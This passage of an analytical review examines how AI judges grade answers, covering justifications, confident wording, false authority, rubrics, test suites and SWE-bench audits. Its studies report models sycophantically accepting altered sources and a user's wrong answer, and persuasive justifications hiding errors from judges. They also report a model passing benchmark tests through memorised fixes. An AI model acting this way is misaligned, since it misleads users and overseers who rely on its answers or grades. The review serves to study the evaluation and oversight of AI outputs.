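An explanation can also expose an error. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (*Justified or Just Convincing?*, 2026) tested whether the reasoning shown with an answer helps a reader decide if it is correct. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 19 undergraduates checked 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. The table shows how often their judgments were right.

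| Raters | Answer only | Answer and justification |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges, immediate verdict | 55% | 85% |
| AI judges, short reasoning first | 85% | 91% |
| Undergraduates | 84% | 81% |

The jump from 55% to 85% exaggerates the benefit. The researchers chose the 40 items so that AI judges' immediate verdicts on the answers alone would be right about half the time. The judges improved just as much when they were given no justification but were allowed to reason briefly. The students' small decline was about four ratings out of 152, so it may be due to chance.

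Even so, the AI judges did better with justifications when they also reasoned themselves. This differs from the image experiment, perhaps because a reader can spot a faulty algebra step in the text but has to check the image to spot a false statement about an X-ray.

Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on five benchmarks. The more accurate a model was, the less its justifications tended to help judges, mostly because its wrong answers were harder to catch. Training on human preferences had a similar effect on a small model called Tulu. Before that training, Tulu's justifications led judges to catch 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers they would otherwise have accepted. The figure fell to 60% afterwards.

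The researchers suggest that preference training makes bad justifications more convincing, which would matter a great deal if a model were trained on a judge's verdicts. But a better model also makes fewer mistakes on easy problems, so its remaining mistakes may be subtler regardless of how it words them. Comparing wrong answers to the same questions before and after training would separate the two explanations.

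### Confident and hesitant wording

Confidence sways judges less consistently than a plausible explanation does. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added expressions of certainty or doubt to answers and had five AI judges choose between pairs of answers. The additions changed verdicts for every judge, though less for the more capable ones. In one of the tasks, judges preferred neutral wording to emphatic wording, the opposite of what the proposed mechanism predicts. In the code experiment described earlier, a weak judge was heavily swayed by a note that called a program's author confident, but the note only made a claim about tone and left the program unchanged.

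Zhu and colleagues rewrote justifications to sound uncertain and usually found a change of less than 0.02 in their measure of how much justifications help. Hedging could still have changed verdicts, because the measure gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If hedging made judges reject both right and wrong answers ten percentage points more often, the two changes would cancel.

People are more easily swayed by confident wording. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowdworkers a model's reasoning about a moral scenario, in hedged, neutral or confident wording. The odds that a reader reported an error were about 39% lower with confident wording than with neutral wording. That figure combines sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made readers less inclined to object in general, much as explanations did with Cai's judges.

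Nobody seems to have published a clinical version of this experiment, in which AI judges and physicians would grade the same wrong answer written both confidently and hesitantly. The graders would need instructions to judge only whether the answer is correct. Otherwise, a physician could reasonably give a better grade to a wrong dose stated hesitantly, because it is less dangerous than one stated confidently.

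### False authority

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models respond to false legal sources. Seven models answered 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU law affects another, for instance by repealing it. They answered from memory, then with the real texts, then with texts altered to point towards a wrong answer. The instructions allowed them to disregard misleading passages. The table shows the accuracy of four models on these questions and, for comparison, on a medical exam.

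| Model | EU law: memory | EU law: real texts | EU law: altered texts | Medicine: memory | Medicine: altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 18.8% |

With the altered legal texts, six of the seven models did worse than random guessing, which would score 25% if each question has four options. GPT-OSS-120B must have given wrong answers to at least 49% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory.

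Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine. Their figures support this only for the two GPT-OSS models. The other five scored between 11% and 19% with altered medical passages, about as badly as in law or worse. The claim that larger models defer more is also weakly supported. Llama was misled least by the altered texts, but it also made the least use of the real ones, so it may have relied less on both.

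Some of this deference is reasonable. Someone who receives what looks like the official text of a regulation has good reason to trust it over memory. The researchers didn't test whether lawyers would do better. The models were also answering questions rather than grading answers. An AI judge would find a false text in the answer it is checking, so it would have more reason to be suspicious.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, a study of dental and jaw X-rays, isolates the effect of authority better because it kept the false claim the same. It gave five models a wrong diagnosis, either as a bare suggestion or with a specialist's endorsement. The endorsement multiplied the odds that a model would accept the diagnosis by 2.92. For example, a model that accepted the bare suggestion 30% of the time would accept the endorsed one 56% of the time. These models,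 too, were making diagnoses rather than grading them. In Cai's experiment, where judges did grade, appeals to authority added nothing on average beyond the effect of a plain explanation.

### Medical judges with the diagnosis in front of them

In *CLExEval*, AI judges passed bad answers even though the judges had the correct diagnosis. Ajmal M. and colleagues collected 142 answers that physicians had scored at 0.25 or below, and counted an answer as passed if a judge scored it at 0.75 or above. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9%, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B 56.7% and Llama 3.1 8B 88.7%. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medicine, passed every answer for which it returned a valid score.

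The researchers attribute this to fluent, well-organised reasoning. One of their own examples suggests another cause, that the judges look for the correct diagnosis anywhere in the text. HuatuoGPT's reasoning correctly pointed to a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was a blockage further down, in the duodenum. The physicians gave the diagnosis 0 and the AI judges gave it full marks. A judge searching the whole text would pass this answer however badly it was written. The researchers report that such mismatches between reasoning and final answer were common.

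The set also contains no good answers, so it can't distinguish a judge misled by fluent writing from one that passes everything. It pools low scores on all seven of the physicians' criteria, so some answers may have failed for a reason other than the diagnosis. And the judges are small or old by the standards of 2026. Still, the result shows that medical training doesn't stop a judge from passing bad answers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) supports this, finding that MedGemma 27B did worse than the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B at catching unsafe actions by clinical AI agents, particularly wrong doses.

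Length and style may still play some part in medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which clinical AI judges tended to favour machine-written answers over human ones, partly because of their length and style. The paper also cites evidence that judges prefer text they find more predictable. That preference would favour machine-written prose even if it were neither longer nor more confident than a physician's.

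### Whether experts fall for the same things

No study has yet given specialists and AI judges the same controlled test of these cues. The 142 *CLExEval* answers can't serve as one because the researchers selected them based on the physicians' verdicts, which excluded any wrong answer that misled the physicians.

Comparisons of AI judges with people suggest that they share some weaknesses. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which both were biased towards authority but differed in how they dealt with misinformation. In the study by Park and colleagues, readers noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details but only 39% of omissions, and models had the same difficulty with omissions. The readers also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations, so even the 39% overstates how well they could detect omissions.

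Experts can more often tell whether an answer is correct without relying on appearances, but they still miss things. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in health care, a GPT-4o judge that had correct answers to compare with flagged some answers for wrongly including medicines that aren't for asthma, an error human reviewers had overlooked.

### Judges that err towards strictness

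The two exceptions in the table from Cai's study became slightly stricter with explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 6 more of the 96 wrong answers with a plain explanation, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 10 more. The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but on a second set of images, explanations made it more lenient, as they did most of the other models.

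Other judges are harsh from the start. Jin and Chen found this with correct programs, and DeLucia and colleagues found it with complete medical answers. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* covers German clinical texts. The judge that caught the most failures in that audit, a version of Qwen3-235B, also raised many false alarms.

When one judge is stricter than another, only experts can say which is right. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) asked clinicians to decide whether 90 answers were safe, mostly ones that GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and a second judge had called safe.

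When errors are rare, a strict judge can raise more false alarms than correct warnings. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, the strongest judge was good at telling an AI agent's unsafe runs from its safe ones, but if only 1% of runs contained an unsafe action, three out of four of its warnings would be false alarms.

An AI judge can also show no clear bias toward leniency or harshness. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a judge with physicians on replies to real patients' questions about surgery. Both sorted the replies into the same four categories and agreed on 93.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.852. Overall, the judge rated the system neither clearly higher nor clearly lower than the physicians did. They disagreed on too few replies for large errors cancelling out to explain this balance.

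## Whether reference answers and rubrics close the gap

A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right tends to go by how plausible it looks. Giving it a reference answer or a rubric usually helps, sometimes a great deal. But the verdict then depends on whoever wrote the reference or rubric, and one mistake in a reference can affect the grade of every answer to that question.

### Comparing instead of solving

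Suppose a model is asked how many ways six people can sit around a circular table, counting rotations as the same arrangement, and it answers 720. Without a reference answer, the judge has to solve the problem itself by fixing one person's seat and arranging the other five, which gives 5! = 120. If the judge is given 120 as the reference, it only has to see that 720 doesn't match. This comparison still takes some skill, because the judge must also recognize "5!" as a correct answer.

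Proofs and treatment plans have no single value to compare with a reference answer, so a rubric divides the overall judgment into narrower questions. For example, "Does the reply tell the patient to stop the medication?" is easier to answer than "Is this a good reply?" In the Korean civil cases, AI judges agreed with one another more when they graded each issue separately than when they gave a single score.

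Adding up many small verdicts also cancels some errors. Suppose an answer meets 15 of 30 criteria and a judge gets each criterion wrong 10% of the time. The judge makes about three errors, but on average half of them raise the score and half lower it, so the total is usually within two points of 15. A lenient judge's errors don't cancel in this way. A judge that wrongly passes 20% of the unmet criteria and makes no other mistakes also makes about three errors, but they all raise the score.

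A rubric helps only if its criteria are easier to judge than the whole answer. One HealthBench criterion requires that a reply contain no factual errors, which is much of what a physician would want to know about it. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, break down GPT-4.1's verdicts on factual accuracy by how two physicians had judged the same replies. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

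| Physicians' verdicts | Replies | Passed by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both passed | 3,396 | 93% |
| One passed, one failed | 1,258 | 83% |
| Both failed | 451 | 55% |

GPT-4.1 passed more than half of the replies that both physicians considered factually wrong. The criterion required it to look for errors but did not identify them.

Kaul and Khurshid use the same counts to argue that agreement with physicians doesn't establish accuracy. GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%, depending on who was right in the disputed cases. The upper end is far-fetched, since both physicians would have to be wrong in all 467 cases where GPT-4.1 contradicted them.

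### Model solutions and marking schemes for proofs

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, six judges scored competition proofs from 0 to 7 with a model solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how far, on average, their scores were from the experts'.

| Judge | Neither | Model solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
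| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the model solution did. It made up for some differences between models, since DeepSeek-R1 with a scheme was more accurate than o3 without one. But in a separate test, Llama 3.1 70B was still more than three points off on average with both a scheme and a model solution.

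For five of the six judges, the scheme alone worked better than the scheme and the model solution together, though sometimes only slightly. Adding the model solution raised the average score each judge gave by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This helped o3, which had been too harsh, but it made the other judges more lenient, and some of them were already lenient. Perhaps a flawed proof looks more complete when the judge can fill its gaps from the model solution, but the researchers didn't test this.

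They did test how strictly the judge should follow the scheme. o3 did best when told to credit valid alternative approaches, while o4-mini and Gemini did best when told to follow the scheme literally. The researchers suggest that weaker models need firmer guidance. A simpler explanation is that the strict instructions lowered all three judges' scores by about 0.3 points, which corrected the two lenient judges and made o3 too harsh. The strict instructions also made all three slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem by quality.

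### Sharing a scheme with the experts

The experts had graded with the same marking schemes the judges received, which makes agreement easier. To see how much this mattered, the researchers gave o3 the model solution and a newly written scheme.

| What o3 received | Average error | Within one point of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model solution only | 1.33 | 65.3% |
| With the experts' scheme | 0.96 | 76.5% |
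| With a new scheme by Gemini | 1.16 | 70.0% |
| With a new scheme by o3 | 1.20 | 70.4% |

The new schemes provided less than half of the original scheme's benefit. The original is described as human-made in this comparison, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it with the same prompt it used for its new scheme, so human authorship can't explain the difference. Much of the difference probably comes from the judge and the experts dividing the seven points in the same way.

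An exam board would want that, because its markers are supposed to share a scheme. For someone who only wants to know whether a proof is valid, the results with new schemes better show how much a rubric helps.

### Whether the judge could have solved the problem

If a reference saves the judge from solving the problem, it should help most when the judge can't solve it. On problems where o3's own proofs scored 2 or less, o3 without aids overrated proofs by 1.4 points on average. On problems where its own proofs scored 5 or more, the aids instead raised the scores it gave by 0.9 points.

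The researchers conclude that when a judge has difficulty solving a problem, this directly impairs its ability to grade proofs of it. This is plausible, but proofs of hard problems also tend to be bad, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's ability to solve them. A judge that gave almost every proof a middling score would overrate proofs on hard problems and underrate them on easy ones, whether or not it could solve the problems. Comparing equally bad proofs of problems that o3 could and couldn't solve would distinguish the two explanations.

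The aids help judges reject hopeless proofs. Two small models wrote proofs of 36 problems, and experts gave about 70% of them zero. DeepSeek-R1's average error in grading these proofs fell from 3.65 points to 0.75 when it received both aids. In another case, a proof of a Putnam problem relied on an inequality that fails for some of the values involved. The unaided judge called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points, while the judge with both aids found the error and gave it 1.

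Part of the improvement is only a shift in the overall level of scores. On the main set, the aids removed o3's tendency to overrate proofs, but its rank correlation with the experts on proofs of the same problem rose only from 0.44 to 0.50. Results were more favourable on a second test where only ranking matters, which required the judge to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. With both aids and five gradings combined, o3 chose proofs that experts scored at 4.14 on average, close to the 4.62 possible with perfect choices. Judges without aids did significantly worse, and judges limited to "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, partly because they couldn't rank one accepted proof above another.

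### Proofs with known errors

Ospanov and colleagues found that these aids helped much less. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, picked a target grade for each copy, and inserted errors that should lower it to that grade under the marking scheme. Two experts graded the 48 altered solutions. They gave the same grade to 58% and were within one point of each other on 85%, with a weighted kappa of 0.76.

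None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the human grades that closely. Fourteen of them were compared with and without the model solution and marking scheme. No judge exceeded a weighted kappa of 0.53 without these aids, and none reached 0.70 with them. When each judge graded every solution 16 times and the most common grade counted, the aids raised the weighted kappa by an average of only 0.06. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without the aids. The researchers found that small models like these often couldn't follow the model solution and invented content instead.

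The small average gain is surprising because the faulty proofs were altered copies of the model solution. A judge could have looked for differences between the two texts, which is much easier than grading an independent proof. The best judges may still be nearly as good as the experts, since 48 solutions to six problems are too few to precisely measure a difference of less than 0.1.

Judges can also use the same material better. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each argument was. The method repeatedly chooses which grade to examine next by finding the highest value of

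$$\hat{\mu}_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_g$ is the average fairness rating for grade $g$ so far, $N_g$ is how often the method has examined that grade, $t$ is the current round, and $c$ sets how much it favours grades it has rarely examined. This concentrates the effort on the grades that are still in contention. Compared with a majority vote of 16 gradings under the previous study's instructions, Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66, so the method seems to help judges that were using the aids badly more than it raises the best result.

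### Whole answers or single sentences

In medicine, *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians agree more when they grade in more detail. The study used 300 answers to 100 questions from real patients. Physicians wrote a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the rest. Six physicians rated either the whole answer or up to six of its sentences, with three physicians for each answer. Both versions came with definitions and examples, so the main difference was how much text the physicians rated at once. The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa, which assumes that guessing would produce each rating equally often.

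| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Medically correct | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated individual sentences instead of whole answers, but much less about relevance. A single sentence can contain a false claim, but its relevance often depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement about risks depends on how the sentence ratings are combined, and it falls from 0.43 to 0.27 if one sentence that mentions a risk is enough for the whole answer to pass. Grading sentences separately is also a poor way to find a missing warning.

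The Randolph's kappa of 0.90 for correctness may overstate the benefit. It corresponds to about 93% raw agreement, but if each physician marked a random 96% of sentences correct, any two would agree about 92% of the time by chance. Randolph's kappa doesn't correct for chance agreement that arises because one label is much more common than the others.

Rating sentences took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Bologna and colleagues suggest rating only three sentences, because the results correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six. But the six include the three, so even unrelated sentence ratings would give a correlation of about 0.7. If one of the six sentences contains a dangerous error, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

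The researchers gave GPT-4o the same two sets of instructions. On correctness and relevance, it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The sentence-by-sentence instructions improved GPT-4o's agreement with the physicians less than they improved agreement among the physicians, but they may have made GPT-4o less sensitive to answer length.

### Judges trained on graded examples

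A judge can also learn a grading standard from examples instead of reading it in a prompt. For *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 52,209 physician verdicts about whether an answer met a criterion. They tested it on 82,500 verdicts about answers from 11 models not represented in its training data. This is a sensible test because a judge that had only learned to recognise particular models' answers would do badly on it.

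The benchmark's main scores nevertheless come from GPT-5.1, which is prompted rather than trained on these physicians' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues prefer it partly because it marks fewer criteria as met, which makes its scores conservative, though strictness alone doesn't bring it closer to physicians. The trained judge serves as a check and a cheaper option that a hospital can run on its own computers.

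Ospanov and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on olympiad proofs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had inserted the errors, so most of the training grades were those the proofs were intended to deserve rather than grades from an expert. In a check of 50 of these proofs, the intended grades agreed with experts' grades with a weighted kappa of 0.78.

With the reference solution and marking scheme, training raised the 9B model's kappa from 0.02 to 0.35 and the 27B model's from 0.36 to 0.47. Without them, both models' kappas stayed below 0.1. The training apparently taught the models to use a marking scheme and avoid extreme leniency, but not to find errors on their own. These results come from artificial proofs made the same way as the training material, so the gains may be smaller on proofs with ordinary mistakes.

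### Good answers that don't match

A marking scheme based on one solution can undervalue another. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, two experts reviewed draft schemes before the researchers settled on a way to generate them. The experts found that the drafts usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. For one olympiad problem about proving a bound, the competition's own scheme instead gave partial credit for proving a weaker bound by any method. A student who did that could earn points under the competition's scheme but none under the generated one.

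The experts' most serious complaint was that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma. They later judged about 85% of the final schemes reasonable and of high quality. The other 15% or so had a more serious problem.

Even with a good marking scheme, a judge can reward an answer for following the scheme's layout. The best o3-based judge sometimes gave high scores to proofs whose sections and lemmas followed the scheme closely although the central claim was false. It also penalized a valid proof by DeepSeek-R1 because the answer began with wrong equations, which the model then abandoned. Human graders marked only the final proof.

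The 48 olympiad solutions with inserted errors all follow the model solution, so they can't be used to measure how often judges reject correct proofs that use a different method. Measuring this would require a set of such proofs, each graded once with the model solution and once without it.

### Criteria that leave out what matters

A score can also mislead even when every criterion is correct. Each ClinConsensus case has exactly 30 equally weighted criteria. To see how many a good answer should meet, Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers. The physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria on average. By GPT-5.1's grading, the 11 AI models' answers met between 40% and 52%.

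It would be wrong to conclude that the models are better doctors. The two sets of answers had different graders, and a long answer can meet many criteria by mentioning everything that might be relevant. A physician who writes three useful sentences will miss many of them. The researchers used the physicians' average as a threshold, so an answer that meets $s$ criteria earns

$$\frac{\max(0,\ s-9)}{21}$$

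of full credit. An answer that meets 9 criteria earns nothing. One that meets 29 earns 95%, even if the thirtieth was the warning about a fatal drug interaction. The threshold filters out answers that meet only a few scattered criteria, but it can't give a dangerous omission more weight than a trivial one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

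### References that are wrong or out of date

Kaul and Khurshid compared all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of conversations started by medical professionals, with clinical guidelines and similar documents.

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| Guideline doesn't mention it | 67 |
| Guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| Guideline says the evidence is lacking or disputed | 9 |
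| Criterion isn't clinical | 150 |

The 28 contradicted criteria are just under 3% of the clinical ones. If each belongs to a different conversation, an answer that follows the guideline would lose points in about 5% of the 525 conversations. The count is uncertain. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did the comparison, and the researchers checked its work but allow for an error rate of up to 3%, about as large as the share of contradictions.

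A contradiction between an answer and a reference also doesn't show which one is wrong. Guidelines can take years to write, and in the meantime physicians may have better evidence. The 2018 American cholesterol guideline centres on LDL cholesterol, while many researchers now prefer apolipoprotein B as a measure of cardiovascular risk. A judge with only that guideline could mark down an answer for relying on apolipoprotein B.

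Drug labels have a related weakness, because they describe approved uses and physicians often prescribe drugs for other uses. Kaul and Khurshid used a published case in which ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, resolved a woman's chronic pancreatitis. The correct answer to their question was that the drug was effective "with low certainty". They gave Gemini the label, which doesn't cover this use, and asked it to check the answer "ineffective". Three versions, including 3.1 Pro, confirmed the wrong answer. With the case report attached, all three chose the right one, and still rejected the drug for an invented patient with pancreatitis caused by alcohol.

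The researchers blame the label, but they also changed the prompt. The first prompt said the user believed "ineffective" was correct and asked for confirmation, while the second asked an open question. Some of the errors may therefore have come from Gemini agreeing with the user. A single case report is also weak evidence that the drug works, so this example shows what a label can leave out but not how often that matters.

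### When the judge trusts an incomplete record

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a judge may rely on a supplied source instead of the text in front of it. The paper tests whether judges notice that an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. The documents were internet technical standards, whose publisher records every replacement, so the researchers knew the right verdict without expert graders.

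Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. In some runs, it also saw an entry from a record of replacements. With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup would have done the same. The researchers then removed half of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
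|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

All four judges did worse with the record than without it. The same thing happened when the researchers removed a different half of the replacements. Changing the entry from "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded" didn't help. Gemini could evidently detect the problem in many cases, because when the reply form included an option to report a conflict between the record and the evidence, it did so for 14 of the 24 documents. The other judges rarely or never used that option.

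Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or calling it an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, though the improvement was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. The warnings also brought back false alarms about older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. When the judges had only the texts, every such document they flagged had almost the same title as the newer one, so part of their success without the record may come from matching titles.

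Other reference answers may influence judges less. Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 study, led by a different Lee, in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. This protects against bad references, but a judge may also ignore a correct reference that conflicts with its own answer.

For checks like this one, a developer can avoid the choice by having a program look up the record and giving the judge only the texts. Based on Gemini's results, the program would catch the 24 replacements still in the record, and the judge would catch 23 of the 24 missing from it. A person would still have to review the judge's false alarms, because an incomplete record can't show which of the judge's objections are right.

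## Whether running code, checking sources and formal proof close the gap

A program can check, without an AI judge, whether a newer document has replaced an old one. Developers can also run code, compare an answer's claims with a source, or verify a proof with software, but each of these checks settles only one question.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
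| Running tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Whether those results are the right ones, whether other inputs matter, and whether the code is well written |
| Comparing claims with a source | The source supports the claims | Whether the source is right, which claims matter, and what the answer leaves out |
| Formal proof checking | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement means what its author intended, and whether the written proof makes the same argument |

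The second check depends on judgment more than the other two, because a language model usually does the comparing.

### How a judge can use a program's results

A developer can run existing tests and show the AI judge the results, or let the judge write and run its own. For the `average_rating` function described earlier, the judge could read that an empty list should give 0 and run this test:

```python
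assert average_rating([]) == 0
```

If a judge runs a function on an empty list and it crashes, the judge doesn't have to work out what the code does with that input, but it still has to choose to test it. Random inputs are a poor substitute for that choice, because 100 random tests will miss a bug that affects one input in 1,000 about 90% of the time.

The judge also needs to know the right result, which here comes from the request. If the request didn't mention empty lists, the test would reveal the crash but not whether the developer wanted a different result. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, it may misread the request the same way both times, so that a wrong program passes.

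### Tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, shows how much depends on the quality of the tests. Each problem is a real issue that developers fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix. The model's change is accepted if it passes hidden tests of the fix and doesn't break anything that worked before. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

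In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, which the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, so they could reject other correct fixes.
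- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails immediately. In another problem, the tests cover three issues but the description covers only one.

OpenAI describes the 59.4% in one place as problems whose tests reject correct solutions, and in another as problems with flawed tests, flawed descriptions or both. The second is more accurate, because a test for a feature missing from the description would be fair if the description mentioned it.

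The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. That is already more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. The rate among those is probably much lower than 59.4%, because the audit covered problems that models repeatedly failed, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. Choosing problems that models fail is also a poor way to find tests that are too easy to pass.

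A model can pass an unfair test if it learned the original fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

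### An audit by agents that could run the tests

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and could read the project's code, run the tests and study failed attempts. A researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task.

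| Share of all 731 tasks | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 27.4% (200 tasks) | 34.1% (249 tasks) |
| Main problem is that tests are too weak | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The agents were AI judges with execution feedback, though they graded benchmark tasks instead of programs. The engineers' reviews largely supported the agents' findings. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a task the agents had flagged, and the two groups' categories overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers formed their own opinion first but could read the automated analysis before choosing their final labels, so those labels weren't fully independent.

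The agent review was weaker at finding tests that let incomplete fixes pass. It named such tests as the main problem less than half as often as the engineers did. To notice one, a reviewer has to imagine a wrong program that would pass the test, and running the existing tests doesn't produce such a program.

The audit can't show how much the agents gained from running code, because OpenAI doesn't compare them with agents that could only read it. A proper comparison would have the same judge grade the same programs with and without running them. Developers would then decide which verdict was right wherever the two differed.

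### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

A project may reject code that passes the tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing who had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

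The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the models' test scores.

The published figures imply that the maintainers would have accepted about 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests. Dividing by 0.68, the acceptance rate for human patches, gives an adjusted rate of 55%, which fits METR's summary that roughly half would not be merged. But the human rate comes from only 47 patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points. That alone puts the adjusted rate anywhere from 46% to 68%, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

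The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10% of bad patches and 68% of good ones, the share of good patches among the AI ones is

$$\frac{0.37 - 0.10}{0.68 - 0.10} \approx 47\%$$

Some rejections were about style or project conventions, which the tests don't cover. In others, maintainers said the patch didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Even when METR accepted any patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models scored only about half as high as on the tests, so objections to final details don't explain the gap.

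These results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found valid patches for only one of those issues. OpenAI's engineers had looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers judged the failed patches themselves. The two results are compatible because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be bad.

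An AI judge that repeats the test result will therefore make both kinds of error. To do better, it has to decide whether a failed test was fair and whether code that passed meets the project's standards. The judge in ProjDevBench, which agreed with reviewers about explicit project rules on 85% of submissions, could help with part of the second task.

### Splitting a medical answer into claims

In medicine, the nearest equivalent to running code is to split an answer into separate claims and compare each with a source. Suppose an answer recommends starting a statin and rechecking liver enzymes in 12 weeks because statins can raise them. A model would treat the two recommendations and the reason as three claims, and label each as supported by the source, not supported or not addressed.

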